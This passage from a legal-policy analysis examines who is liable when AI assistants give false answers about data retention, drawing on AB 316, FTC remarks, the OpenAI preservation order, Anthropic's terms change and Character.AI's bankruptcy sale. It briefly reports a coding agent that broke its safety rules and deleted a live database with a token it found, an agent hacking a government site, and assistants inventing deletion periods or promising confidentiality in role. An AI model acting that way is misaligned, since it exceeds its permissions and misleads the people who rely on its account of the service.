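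A safe harbour protects companies whose AI identifies itself clearly at the start of a conversation and throughout it, but only from a charge of failing to disclose that the user is talking to AI. It would not protect a company whose assistant repeatedly announced "I am an AI" but gave a false answer about data. The Utah Legislature's *S.B. 256* extends the idea to defamation, so a defendant cannot escape a libel claim by showing that generative AI created the words.

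California's law, AB 316, is broader because it is not limited to consumer protection or to chatbots. Under *Civil Code section 1714.46*, a defendant that "developed, modified, or used" AI may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The law is also narrower, since it addresses only that defense. In the Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), the bill's author justifies it by saying that AI has coaxed children into self-harm and even suicide.

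The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025) used Air Canada as its example of a company attempting this defence but acknowledged no known case of a defendant succeeding with it, so the bill was a precaution. TechNet, an industry group, and the California Chamber of Commerce objected that courts might read the bill to exclude any evidence about how an AI system behaved. The final text lets defendants present evidence about causation, whether the harm was foreseeable, and other parties' share of the fault. A law firm's commentary, Mondaq's *California Eliminates the Autonomous AI Defense*, calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted".

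The words "harm to the plaintiff" are the main limit when a false answer is about data. Someone whose conversations stayed on a server longer than an assistant said may be unable to show any harm, and then there is no defence to rule out. A provider facing a negligence claim could also still argue that it could not have foreseen the particular falsehood. Utah's wording is more helpful to a state bringing a deception case, because it presupposes that a statement made by AI can itself break the law.

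### The FTC chairman on "rogue" agents

In October 2026, Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*, a column for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, carried the headline "The FTC says your company's agents are your problem", referring to AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools. The column reported remarks by FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson at a Reuters event in Austin on September 25. The FTC had not issued a rule or policy on the subject. Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, describes the remarks as the chairman's "enforcement instinct", with no statute, rule or court decision behind them. According to Forkast, the Congressional Research Service had found in July that there was no federal guidance specifically about AI agents.

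WCBM's *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI* (2026) quotes FTC Chairman Ferguson's response to a question about an OpenAI agent that hacked an Australian government website. He promised to resist "anthropomorphizing" such tools and rejected the idea that they "break loose" or have desires of their own. He said that in many of these incidents, companies' audit trails, the records of what a system was told to do and what it did, had shown that the AI was following instructions. He argued that "the man who wielded the hammer" should face the consequences.

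This clearly weighs against the argument that a chatbot is responsible for its own actions. But it assumes that the tool followed an instruction, and nobody instructs an assistant to hallucinate a deletion period. The hammer comparison also fits chatbots poorly, because the user who asked the question is the one using the tool when it gives the false answer. Hand's reasoning about salespeople fits better because it does not require that anyone followed instructions.

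Brinsa describes an April 2026 incident at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. A coding agent broke its written safety rules and deleted the company's live customer database in about nine seconds, using an access token it had found in an unrelated file. Brinsa argues that because people had left that access within the agent's reach, the company could not sensibly treat the agent as an outsider. A provider that lets a model answer questions about data without giving it reliable information is in a comparable position.

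Ferguson has also opposed making AI companies liable for everything their products can do. As a commissioner in 2024, he dissented from a case against Rytr, a writing tool that could generate fake customer reviews. He argued that a company selling a product with lawful uses should be liable only if it knows, or has reason to know, that the buyer will use it to break the law. The FTC set aside its order against Rytr in December 2025. Ferguson's argument concerned customers who might use a product to deceive other people. It would not protect a provider whose own assistant misleads users about the provider's data practices.

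Zweifel-Keegan concludes from the remark about audit trails that companies will need permanent, unalterable logs of instructions and permissions to survive an investigation under Section 5. One remark is weak support for such a broad conclusion, but these records would be valuable in a dispute about a false answer. They could show whether the provider gave the model a false statement, left out the relevant fact, or supplied the right answer, which the model then contradicted.

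The FTC may already be asking for records of this kind. International Business Times' *The FTC Is Reportedly Opening a Major Probe* (2026) reported on September 30 that the agency planned to demand information and testimony from top executives at leading AI companies. According to Zweifel-Keegan, the investigation covers OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and reportedly includes how they handle consumers' data. It began after security incidents involving AI agents, and the reported subjects do not include what assistants tell users about their data.

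### A false deletion period instead of a false fare

Suppose a customer asks an AI assistant how long the company keeps conversations. It replies, "We delete your chats after 30 days", and links to a privacy policy that correctly says three years. Most of what Moffatt had to prove also applies here.

| What the claimant must prove | Air Canada's fare | The 30-day deletion claim |
|---|---|---|
| Duty of care | Moffatt was the airline's customer | The user is the provider's customer, though the provider might dispute this if the service is free |
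| False statement | The airline did not allow claims after travel | The provider keeps chats for three years |
| Carelessness | The chatbot contradicted the airline's own page | The provider knew its retention period and could have tested the answer |
| Reasonable reliance | Moffatt had no reason to trust the page over the chatbot | The same applies, and the user cannot inspect the servers |
| Loss | $650.88 in extra fares | Often nothing that the user can express in money |

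The user might have better evidence of reliance than Moffatt did. A saved conversation would show the user asking about deletion, getting the false answer, and then disclosing private information, possibly all within a minute. This would not prove that the user would otherwise have withheld the information, but the sequence makes the claim of reliance believable, as it did when Moffatt asked about the discount and then booked.

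The main obstacle to a similar claim about data handling is proving loss. The tribunal could compare two prices for the same flight, but there is no standard price for having a conversation stored for 30 days instead of three years, and many users pay nothing. A subscriber could argue that a service with quicker deletion is worth more than the one they received, but any figure would be a guess unless they had a comparison, such as a more expensive plan with shorter retention.

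Damages for misrepresentation are supposed to put people in the position they would have been in without the false statement. A user who had not been misled might have disclosed nothing, leaving the provider with nothing to store. A payment does not restore that position, but an order to delete the conversation, like the deletion duty in Amazon's Alexa settlement, comes much closer.

A data breach could change the calculation, depending on when it happened. If hackers stole the conversation on day 200, the user could argue that it would already have been deleted if the assistant's statement had been true, and claim the cost of dealing with identity theft or blackmail. If hackers stole it on day 20, they would have got it under either retention period, so the user would have to argue that they would never have shared the information with a service that kept it for three years.

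Most people who receive the false answer will never experience a breach, or will never find out about one, so they would have a weak negligence claim even if the provider had known for months that the answer was wrong. The FTC does not need to prove reliance or loss, so it could win a deception case over the same answer even if no user could recover anything in small claims court.

### When one company builds the model and another offers it

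Many assistants involve at least two companies. Snap provides My AI, for example, and OpenAI makes the model behind it. If My AI gives a false answer about data, each company can try to blame the other, and Sookman expects much of the argument in future cases to be about which company is to blame.

From the user's point of view, the provider is the natural defendant. It put its name on the assistant, chose the model, writes the instructions, and knows how long it keeps conversations on its own servers. Goodman was responsible for his salespeople even though his contracts made them independent, and a provider should likewise be responsible for its assistant even if it bought the model from somebody else. The user has never seen the provider's contract with the model maker, though that contract may determine which of them eventually pays.

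The model maker's responsibility is less clear. *Goodman* repeats an established rule that a company violates the Act if it gives somebody else "a means of consummating a fraud". Read broadly, this could cover a model that tends to make false claims about privacy. But the model maker usually doesn't know how long each of its business customers keeps data, and a general-purpose model, unlike a deceptive sales brochure, has many honest uses. Under Ferguson's view in the Rytr case, the model maker would need to know, or have reason to know, that a business customer would use the model to deceive people. Repeated warnings that the model invents deletion policies might come close to meeting that standard, particularly if the model maker kept recommending it for customer service.

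California's AB 316 applies to both companies because one developed the AI and the other used it. Neither can blame the AI, but each can present evidence that the other was at fault. Brinsa proposes asking who created the relevant condition, who could reasonably have prevented the harm, and what each company knew. Under that approach, the outcome for a false answer about data depends on where the error began.

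If the provider never told the model how long it keeps chats, and the model guessed, the provider is mainly at fault because it had that information. The model maker may share some blame if it trained the model in a way that encourages guessing.

If the provider put the correct period in the system prompt and the model contradicted it, the model maker may be more at fault. Under *Standard Distributors*, the provider would still be answerable to the public, because careful instructions did not protect the encyclopedia company. The provider might recover some of its costs from the model maker, depending on their contract. It would also have to explain why it missed the problem in testing.

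The most sympathetic provider is one that passes on a false statement from the model maker. Suppose the model maker assures the provider that it deletes its copies of conversations after 30 days, but keeps them for a year. The assistant then repeats the 30-day figure as instructed. It would be reasonable to order the provider to correct the answer, but not to impose a large penalty on it unless it had ignored signs that the assurance was wrong. The model maker never spoke to the user, but it made a false promise about data to a business customer, and FTC staff warned in 2024 that companies selling access to models could be liable for such promises.

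## Promises overtaken by events: preserved chats, new policies and a bankruptcy sale

A provider's statement about data can be true when made and become false later. Snapchat's claim that it did not track location became false this way in 2012, and the FTC charged the company with deception. AI assistants are more prone to this problem than privacy policies, because a model's training text ends at some date while its provider's practices keep changing.

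In 2025 a court forced OpenAI to keep chats that users had deleted, and Anthropic chose to change its terms. In 2026 Character.AI went bankrupt and put its users' chats up for sale with its platform. These companies had very different amounts of warning that their statements would become outdated, which affects how soon each should be held responsible for them.

### The order to keep deleted ChatGPT chats

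The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. They argued that deleted ChatGPT conversations might show people using the service to read articles without paying. In January 2025, according to Malwarebytes' *OpenAI forced to preserve ChatGPT chats*, Judge Ona Wang denied their request for an order preserving those conversations but asked why OpenAI could not separate and anonymise them. In May she ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted.

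OpenAI usually erased deleted chats from its systems within 30 days. On June 5, 2025, it told users in *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* that the order overrode this practice for Free, Plus, Pro and Team accounts. The order also covered businesses that build on OpenAI's models through its programming interface (API), unless they had an agreement under which OpenAI stores nothing. ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu were exempt. The order also applied to temporary chats, according to VentureBeat's *Sam Altman calls for 'AI privilege' as OpenAI clarifies court order*.

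OpenAI's duty to save new material ended on September 26, 2025. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data*, notes that the judge's October order still required OpenAI to keep the logs it had already saved and data from accounts that the Times had flagged. OpenAI said it no longer had to keep conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK, but would still store some other data dating from April to September.

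Suppose ChatGPT had told users throughout that year, "We erase deleted chats within 30 days." Whether that was true would have depended on the account type and which chat the user meant.

| Chat the user asked about | Was the 30-day answer true? |
|---|---|
| Free, Plus, Pro or Team chat deleted in June 2025 | No |
| Enterprise or Edu chat deleted in June 2025 | Yes |
| Free chat deleted in November 2025 | Yes, unless the Times had flagged the account |
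| Free chat from outside Europe, deleted in June, with the user asking in November | Probably not, because OpenAI still held data from that period |

The saved data begins in April, before the order, probably because OpenAI had not yet erased chats that users deleted in the preceding 30 days. If so, someone who deleted a chat in late April could have received and acted on a correct answer about it that became false a few weeks later. The assistant could have avoided this only by mentioning that a court could intervene.

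OpenAI's written policy promised permanent deletion within 30 days, except for data the company had to keep for legal or security reasons, so it remained literally true throughout the summer of 2025. An assistant that gave only the 30-day figure would have left out the exception that made the policy true. Repeating the exception might not have been enough either, because most readers would take it to cover unusual cases, such as a subpoena about one person's account, when it actually covered nearly every consumer who used ChatGPT that summer.

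OpenAI kept these chats because a court ordered it to. It fought the order, saying that it conflicted with the company's privacy commitments. The order justifies keeping the chats, but it hardly excuses a wrong answer about whether they were kept, since OpenAI knew about the order from the start and was free to tell users. The publishers' side would have had little reason to want users left uninformed. The judge had suggested in January that users who heard about the case might delete chats to hide what they had done, but deleting a chat no longer destroyed the evidence once the order was in force.

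OpenAI could have stopped promising deletion without qualification before it knew every detail of the court's order. It could fairly have asked for some days to work out those details, since the court did not clarify until May 27 that Enterprise accounts were exempt. In the meantime, it could have had ChatGPT say that a court had ordered OpenAI to keep some deleted chats and that the company could not currently guarantee erasure. A model whose training ended before May 2025 could only have learned of the order from its instructions or a web search, so the correction had to come from OpenAI.

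A company that had built its own assistant on OpenAI's API might have told its users, accurately, that neither it nor OpenAI kept chats beyond 30 days. The order made that statement false, although the company was not a party to the lawsuit. It would be unreasonable to blame the company before it had notice, which it had by June 5 at the latest if it was following OpenAI's announcements.

The same lawsuit could also make an assistant's answers about data sharing false. In June OpenAI said the preserved data would not automatically go to the Times. The Decoder reports that the Times wanted 120 million logs as evidence and OpenAI offered a sample of 20 million, estimating that the larger number would take about 36 weeks to prepare instead of twelve. In November 2025 Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the 20 million with identifying details removed, and the district judge upheld that decision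 in January 2026. An assistant that promised "nobody outside OpenAI will see your chats" would then have been wrong for anyone whose chats were in the sample. OpenAI's October update had been more careful, saying it would not hand over the data it was storing "at this time", a qualifier that a model summarising the page could easily leave out.

### Anthropic's change of terms

Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, changed its rules on using and keeping consumer chats. In *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), dated August 28, the company asked people on its Free, Pro and Max plans whether it could train on their chats. It would keep the chats for five years if they agreed and for the existing 30 days if they did not. Business customers were unaffected.

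Wheeler (2025) compared Anthropic's old and new policies in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, written for the Open Terms Archive, which tracks changes in companies' terms. The old policy let Anthropic train on a user's chats only if the user had switched this on, while the new one allowed it unless the user switched it off.

A model trained on older text would tend to generate the statement that Anthropic does not train on chats without permission and keeps them for 30 days. That statement would mislead a user who had left the training setting on, because Anthropic could use their chats and would keep them for about five years. The 30-day figure would be correct, by luck, for a user who had switched training off.

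The new terms applied only to new or resumed chats. A user could ask about retention in August, receive a correct answer of 30 days, and resume the chat in November after allowing training. The five-year rule would then apply to that chat, with the old answer still visible in it.

The 30-day figure was itself once new. Anthropic's *Updates to our Acceptable Use Policy* announced it as a change to the default period, so a model that relied on even older pages would give a different answer. Summaries written by people also go out of date. Goldfarb's *Updates to Anthropic’s Claude AI Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), a law firm's note from September 17, gave existing users until September 28 to make their choice, but Anthropic's announcement now gives October 8. The note was probably correct when it was written, but it can still end up in a model's training text.

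There is little reason for a grace period here. Anthropic picked the date and had a pop-up ready to ask existing users to choose. A company that can prepare a pop-up before an announcement can also prepare its assistant's answer, so an outdated answer would be its fault from the first day.

Anthropic's best defence would be the pop-up. Existing users had to make the choice on screen before they could continue using Claude after October 8, and a person who has just read about five-year retention is not easily misled by an assistant that says 30 days. The defence is weaker against someone who asks six months later, because people forget. It is weakest against someone who leaves the pop-up undecided and asks the assistant what to do. If the assistant says that Anthropic never trains on chats without permission, the user may see no reason to change a setting that already gives that permission.

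### When each source becomes correct

An imaginary provider makes the same change on the same dates. Its system prompt contains nothing about retention at first, so the assistant relies on the model's training text. A week after the announcement, the provider adds the new rule to the system prompt. The following March it launches a new model, trained on text up to the end of December.

| Date | What happens | Policy page | System prompt | Training text |
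|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 27, 2025 | The old policy still applies | Correct | Silent | Correct |
| August 28 | The provider announces the change, and some users accept immediately | Correct | Silent | Out of date |
| September 4 | The provider updates the system prompt | Correct | Correct | Out of date |
| October 8 | The deadline for choosing passes | Correct | Correct | Out of date |
| March 1, 2026 | The new model replaces the old one | Correct | Correct | Contains both policies |

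The policy page is correct on the first day and the system prompt is correct a week later, but the training text may never be entirely correct. The new model's training text includes four months of pages about the new policy and perhaps years of pages about the old one, many of them undated. If the provider assumes the new model knows the policy and removes the line about it from the system prompt in March, the model may give the old answer again.

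Suppose that 1,000 people a day who have allowed training ask how long the provider keeps their chats, and the assistant always gives the old answer until someone corrects it. Updating the system prompt after a week would result in 7,000 false answers, while waiting 185 days for the new model would result in 185,000.

So a provider can't reasonably say that it was waiting to retrain the model. A delay of a single week is a harder case. Section 5 sets no fixed grace period, and all 7,000 people were told something false. But if a state court counted each answer as a violation at the $5,000 rate from the New Mexico case against Meta, the penalty for that week would be $35 million. That seems excessive for a provider that was a few days late with an honest update, which is more a reason for courts and agencies to consider promptness when they set penalties than a reason to treat the answers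 as lawful.

### Toysmart and the word "never"

A provider can also make a promise about the future that it later can't afford to keep. Toysmart.com was an online toy shop, majority-owned by a Disney subsidiary. According to the FTC, its privacy policy stated from September 1999 that customers' information "will never be shared with a third party". On May 22, 2000, the company announced that it was closing, and it offered its customer list, which included children's names and birthdates, for sale with its other assets.

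The FTC sued Toysmart on July 10. Toysmart may have been sincere in 1999, but in the deception count the FTC compared its promise with its later conduct, not with its original intent. The FTC also interpreted the policy as a promise never to disclose, sell or offer to sell the information. Under that interpretation, Toysmart broke its promise by offering the list for sale, even before anyone bought it.

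The parties reached a settlement within two weeks. CNN Money's *FTC, Toysmart.com settle* (2000) reports that the settlement allowed Toysmart to sell the list only with the whole website, and only to a retailer in a related business. Toysmart also had to destroy data it had collected from children without a parent's consent. The buyer would have to use the remaining data as Toysmart had promised.

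The commissioners approved this by three votes to two. Thompson voted in favor but wrote in *Statement of Commissioner Mozelle W. Thompson* that "the company's lack of success does not extinguish this important obligation". Orson Swindle voted against it because "'never' really means never", as quoted in E-Commerce Times' *After the Toysmart Debacle*. Anthony also dissented, arguing in *Statement of Commissioner Sheila F. Anthony* that a similar buyer was no substitute for giving customers notice and a choice. None of the three thought that bankruptcy had cancelled the promise, though they disagreed about what would satisfy it.

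Attorneys general from 39 states also objected to the sale, according to Computerworld's *FTC settles Toysmart*. The bankruptcy court declined to accept the settlement that August, Open Textbooks reports. The list never reached a new owner. *FTC vs. Toysmart* (Bronski, Chen and colleagues, 2001) reports that the Disney subsidiary agreed to pay Toysmart's creditors $50,000 so it could destroy the database.

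Toysmart also led to a restriction on selling personal information in bankruptcy, and Senator Patrick Leahy cited the case in support of the change. It applies if the company's privacy policy, on the day the bankruptcy case begins, prohibits transferring that information to unaffiliated parties. A sale that breaks the policy then requires a hearing and a consumer privacy ombudsman, an independent expert who advises the court.

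A company can avoid this restriction by writing a right of transfer into its policy. The DNA-testing company 23andMe had done so, and Midpage's *Chrome Holding Co* summarises the ruling that allowed its sale. The ombudsman had recommended asking customers to opt in. The buyer agreed to preserve the existing privacy policy.

### Character.AI's chats at auction

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). The company had told users in its privacy policy that "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration" and that it "may disclose certain information" in connection with a sale of its assets.

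The company argued that the second statement permitted it to transfer user data. The US Trustee, the Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcy cases, disagreed. Bot Mutiny's *DOJ Trustee Office Says Privacy Ombudsman Is Needed Over Possible Sale* (2026) quotes the Trustee's objection that the statement was "ambiguous" because it mentioned disclosing personal information but not selling or transferring it. The Trustee also pointed out that the company had updated its policy on July 1, apparently while it was looking for a buyer.

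The clause was not new, though the timing looks bad. *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026) found a similar one in the version from August 2025, and ConductAtlas recorded the same sentence in May 2026. Events may therefore not have overtaken the promise. A user who read "we do not sell" on its own may have been misled long before the company ran out of money.

Character.AI can reasonably answer that "selling personal information" in a privacy policy usually suggests a trade with data brokers or advertisers, and that most people know a business can change hands with its customers' accounts. The company repeated this distinction after the auction, saying that it was not selling user data "to a data buyer" and that users would keep access to their chats. The FTC accepted a similar distinction when it agreed to let Toysmart's list be sold with the whole website.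 But the Toysmart settlement also bound the buyer to the seller's promises, unlike the terms Character.AI proposed in November.

Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, examined the contract Character.AI signed on November 16 with a bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC. The contract required a court order moving the chats "without requiring any further consent". Character.AI gave the bidder assurances about privacy consents and the treatment of minors, but these expired when the sale closed, and the contract set no privacy rules for the buyer to follow afterward.

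A coalition of 42 attorneys general objected to the auction plan on November 23. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026) reported that it involved more than 21 million US accounts, including more than 2.1 million registered to minors. The states argued that the buyer could ignore deletion requests and pass the data on again, and they contrasted the plan with the company's statement that it did not sell personal information. They also noted that the bidder had existed for one day when Character.AI selected it.

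The same company won the auction with a much higher bid. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), published on December 2, gives the price as more than $32 million in cash and other consideration. User information moves with the platform, except for under-18s' accounts and their associated data. The buyer says it is committed to maintaining Character.AI's privacy standards, but this statement in a press release is weaker than a condition in the court's order would be. The judge was due to consider the order on December 7 and 8. An ombudsman, Lucy Thompson, was to advise on the sale, according to Nguyen's *Keeping Kids Safe* (2026).

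Leaving out minors' accounts answers a large part of the states' objection, provided the company knows which accounts belong to minors. A 15-year-old who registered as an adult could still have their chats transferred. The announcement also doesn't make clear what happens to chats that a 19-year-old user had at 16. The buyer also gets the AI models, and Kentucky alleges that Character.AI reused people's data to train its model, so the models being sold may already draw on excluded users' data. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, urged the court to pause the sale until it knew how the company had built its models.

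As the seller, Character.AI knew about the sale without being notified. By November 14, when it named a bidder for the platform, it had no excuse for letting an assistant recite "we do not sell personal information" without mentioning the auction. The answer also mattered more than usual then, because a user who knew about the sale could still try to delete their account before the planned closing on December 31.

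The company's silence in July would be harder to fault, because businesses negotiate sales in confidence and talks often fail. But its assistant could have answered truthfully in July, without revealing any talks, by saying that the company does not sell chats to data brokers but that a new owner could receive them if the company is sold. That answer would have been just as accurate a year earlier and would not have needed an update in November.

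The bankruptcy restriction depends on the policy in force on October 12, 2026, whereas deception depends on what users had been told when they decided to share something. A therapist character had promised some of them confidentiality. *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the Trustee's filing quoted such promises alongside the written policy. A transfer could therefore comply with the Bankruptcy Code and still break a promise that had persuaded a user to share information.

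Those users may have trouble getting a remedy. The November contract called for a finding that the buyer is not liable for anyone's interactions with Character.AI before the closing. If the court's order includes that protection, a user who was misled in 2025 could have a claim only against the bankrupt company, even though the new owner would hold the user's conversations.

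## The FTC's 2026 proposal on AI accuracy and the defence of honest error

Providers will often be able to say that a false answer about data was an honest mistake, either because the model made something up or because nobody updated it in time. Section 5 does not require intent, so this has never been a complete defence. But in July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement under which hallucinations would not in themselves violate the law. The agency was concerned with political bias in AI systems, not privacy, but a provider could cite the statement's broad wording when its assistant gives a made-up deletion period.

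### What the FTC proposed

The statement originated in Executive Order 14365, which President Trump signed on December 11, 2025. The order, as quoted by the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), told the FTC to explain when Section 5 overrides state laws that require "alterations to the truthful outputs of AI models". It gave the FTC 90 days, but the agency took until July 1. The commissioners voted 2-0 to seek comments, and the agency's announcement named Colorado's AI law as one that appeared to coerce companies into altering their models' output (FTC, 2026).

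The FTC argues that AI companies have told consumers, explicitly and implicitly, that their systems try to produce the best answer that technology and resources allow. PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) lists some of the advertising the agency relied on, including xAI's description of Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion" and Anthropic's description of Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure". The FTC reasons that consumers therefore expect accuracy, so a company that secretly steers its system toward some other goal may deceive them. Its example is a developer that trains a model to correct what the developer believes are "historical injustices" in the facts. Under the proposal, trying to comply with a state law would not excuse the deception.

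A company could avoid the charge by disclosing its other goal. The FTC requires it to make clear that it is "prioritizing objectives different than those consumers requested or would otherwise expect" (quoted in Compliance Alliance's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, 2026). According to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), a disclosure buried in the terms of service might not be enough, and neither might a single notice that later marketing obscured.

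This kind of disclosure would do little to correct a false answer about data. If a provider announced that it had designed its assistant to be comforting, users would learn something about the company's aims but still wouldn't know whether it stored their conversations.

The FTC's proposal excludes hallucinations in a footnote, which the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office (2026) quotes in its comment. The FTC holds that hallucinations do not "in and of themselves raise issues under Section 5", because they come from "technological and resource limitations" rather than from a decision to put other goals ahead of what users expect.

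That makes sense for a question about history. If a company has represented that its system tries to be accurate, a wrong date does not make the representation false, because the system may have tried and failed. But a statement such as "we delete your chats after 30 days" is itself a representation about the provider's service, provided that a court attributes the assistant's words to the provider. If the provider keeps the chats for three years, the user has received a false description of the service, however hard the system tried to be accurate. The FTC's argument from marketing doesn't address this situation, which the agency probably did not have in mind.

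According to Arnold & Porter, a company may still be liable under the FTC's proposal for misrepresenting how often ordinary hallucinations occur. Suppose that 1% of the questions an assistant receives are about data handling, and that it gets 30% of those wrong. These errors add only 0.3 percentage points to its overall error rate, so the provider could truthfully advertise 98% accuracy even though its answers about data handling are much less reliable. To call that advertisement deceptive, the FTC would need to show that consumers apply the overall figure to questions about data handling.

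The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) does not appear to have become final, as its Federal Register entry still described it as a proposal at the end of August. Even a final version would not bind the courts. Sayyed points out that since the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision in 2024, judges interpret Section 5 without deferring to the agency's policy views. But the FTC would find it awkward to sue over a hallucination after announcing that hallucinations raise no issue, and any provider it sued would quote the footnote in its defence.

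### Four false answers under the exclusion

How much the footnote would help a provider depends on why its assistant gave the false answer. The table lists four reasons an assistant might falsely say that nobody at the company keeps or reads the user's chats.

| Origin of the false answer | Would the exclusion cover it? |
|---|---|
| The model had no information about retention or human review and guessed | Probably, going by the wording |
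| The model was playing a therapist and promised confidentiality to stay in character | Unclear, because the provider chose the persona or allowed it |
| The provider instructed the model to reassure users about privacy | No |
| The model guessed, users complained, and the provider left the answer uncorrected | Unclear at first, and less likely as time passes |

The guess is the provider's best case, although "technological limitation" describes it poorly. An assistant can already state its own company's retention period if someone puts the period in the system prompt. The phrase fits better when the provider has done this and the model still states a different one. A provider that supplied the period and tested the answer therefore deserves the exclusion more than one that supplied nothing, but the FTC's wording would protect both.

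A persona involves a design decision, because the company wants characters to stay in role, and a therapist in role promises confidentiality. Whether this counts as steering depends on what users expect. The FTC accepts that AI systems serve several objectives at once and that consumers often expect them to. Someone who opens a role-play app presumably expects role-play, but may not expect the role to determine the answer when they ask where their own words go. Sayyed complains that the FTC never explains which undisclosed objectives defeat consumers' expectations, and that explanation would decide the case of a therapist character.

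If a provider instructs its model to reassure users, the exclusion does not apply, because the provider has put users' comfort ahead of the truth. The FTC would hardly need its new theory in that case, because the company has effectively written the false claim itself. In practice, the instruction is more likely to be softer, such as "don't worry users about privacy". A model could follow that by changing the subject. If it instead told users that the company keeps none of their data, the provider could argue that the model went further than the instruction required, and the FTC could reply that the provider should have expected this.

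On errors that persist, the attorneys general caution that hallucinations "may eventually be abatable outputs stemming from developers' design choices", according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office. That is a prediction about hallucinations in general, but it is already largely true of errors about a data retention period, because a provider can usually correct the answer with one sentence.

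A provider that left the error in place could rely on the word "resource" in the footnote and argue that it had hundreds of reported errors and fixed the dangerous ones first. That could excuse a delay of a few weeks, but it would hardly excuse waiting a year to make a correction that takes an afternoon.

Sayyed supports both the exclusion and the rule that a company's motive is irrelevant. These positions are compatible because a company that steers its outputs for good reasons has still chosen to steer them. But if the FTC applied the exclusion to a provider's claims about its own service, it would have to ask whether the provider had chosen the false answer. That would bring back much of the inquiry into fault that the 1983 test leaves out.

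### What the critics objected to

The proposal drew criticism from free-market groups, civil liberties groups and states. Sayyed, who ran the FTC's policy planning office from 2018 to 2021, thinks the agency assumed a promise without proving it. He considers advertising lines such as "Like an expert in your pocket" to be puffery, meaning vague boasts that consumers do not take literally. He argues that the FTC needs surveys or similar evidence to find an implied promise in them, and that it should be cautious about presuming that such a promise is material.

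These objections do little to help a provider whose assistant answered a direct question. "We don't keep your chats" is an express claim, and its meaning is clear without a survey. Sayyed also recommends limiting the theory to things the FTC can verify, such as whether a system "avoided specified data", and a retention period easily meets that standard. However, he wants to expand the footnote to protect ordinary balancing between objectives, which might help the maker of a therapist character.

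In *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026), Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation call on the FTC to withdraw the proposal. They argue that Section 5 covers what a company claims about its product, not the content of an expressive product. In their view, the FTC can still regulate AI companies' "data practices, security representations, billing, and marketing claims", but not "the substance of what their systems say". An AI system's false answer about data storage is both a representation about data practices and something the system says.

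Their own analogy suggests an answer. They ask readers to imagine the FTC requiring newspapers to be accurate or else carry a prominent disclaimer, which would plainly be unconstitutional. But a newspaper that printed a false notice about what it does with subscribers' addresses could not defend it as editorial judgment, because the notice describes the newspaper's dealings with its customers, even though it appears in the same paper as the editorials.

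The groups do support some factual disclosures. They suggest that a law requiring companies to publish system prompts might survive a constitutional challenge, and cite a 2026 study in which 89% of participants favoured some level of system prompt transparency. Publication would let outsiders see whether a provider had instructed its assistant to reassure users or had told it nothing about retention.

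ICLE argues that competition already disciplines companies whose chatbots give bad answers, and it cites Google's quick revision of its chatbot after public criticism of ideologically charged outputs. The public could see what was wrong with those outputs, but users usually can't tell when an answer about data storage is false, so they have no reason to complain or switch.

The states were mainly concerned about the FTC's claim to override their laws. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, writing for 21 attorneys general, argued that only Congress or the courts can do that.

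The FTC's theory about overriding state law would not apply to a state deception case over a false data-handling statement, because it concerns laws that make companies alter truthful outputs. A state that penalises a false answer about storage is asking for a truthful one. The hallucination footnote is a greater threat to such a case because some states, including Massachusetts and Florida, direct their courts to give weight to the FTC's interpretations of Section 5. If the statement became final, a provider sued in Massachusetts could cite the footnote, even though the state's attorney general had opposed it.

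Several critics still accept the kind of case that a false answer about data would present. ICLE agrees that the FTC may investigate whether providers "honor their concrete representations". Free Press (2026), a media advocacy group, contrasts the proposal with the agency's earlier, narrower cases over deceptive claims about what AI products could do, including the accuracy of face recognition software.

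### Warnings that AI makes mistakes

Providers can also argue that they have told users not to trust the assistant. ICLE collects examples of such warnings from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Gab AI, xAI and Google. OpenAI states that accuracy "will never reach 100%", and Anthropic instructs people in its consumer terms not to rely on outputs without independently confirming them. Many services also display a short warning under the text box. On this view, a reasonable user treats every answer as provisional, including answers about data storage.

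A Georgia court accepted a similar argument in *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a defamation case. Frederick Riehl, who edited a website about guns, asked ChatGPT in 2023 to summarise a lawsuit. ChatGPT falsely described Mark Walters, a radio host, as a defendant accused of embezzlement. Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI without a trial. She held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact, given OpenAI's general warnings and ChatGPT's statement that it could not open the link Riehl supplied. She also found no evidence of negligence and no damages that Walters could recover.

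Riehl was much better able to check the AI's answer than someone asking about their own data. He had access to the lawsuit and established within about an hour and a half that the accusation was false. A user can check the answer only against the privacy policy and, as in Air Canada's case, has no particular reason to trust one over the other.

The legal tests differ too. Walters had to prove at least negligence, so evidence of OpenAI's efforts to reduce errors helped the company. Section 5 does not require proof of negligence. Warnings are still relevant to whether an answer would mislead reasonable users, but *Walters* does not show that they settle the question.

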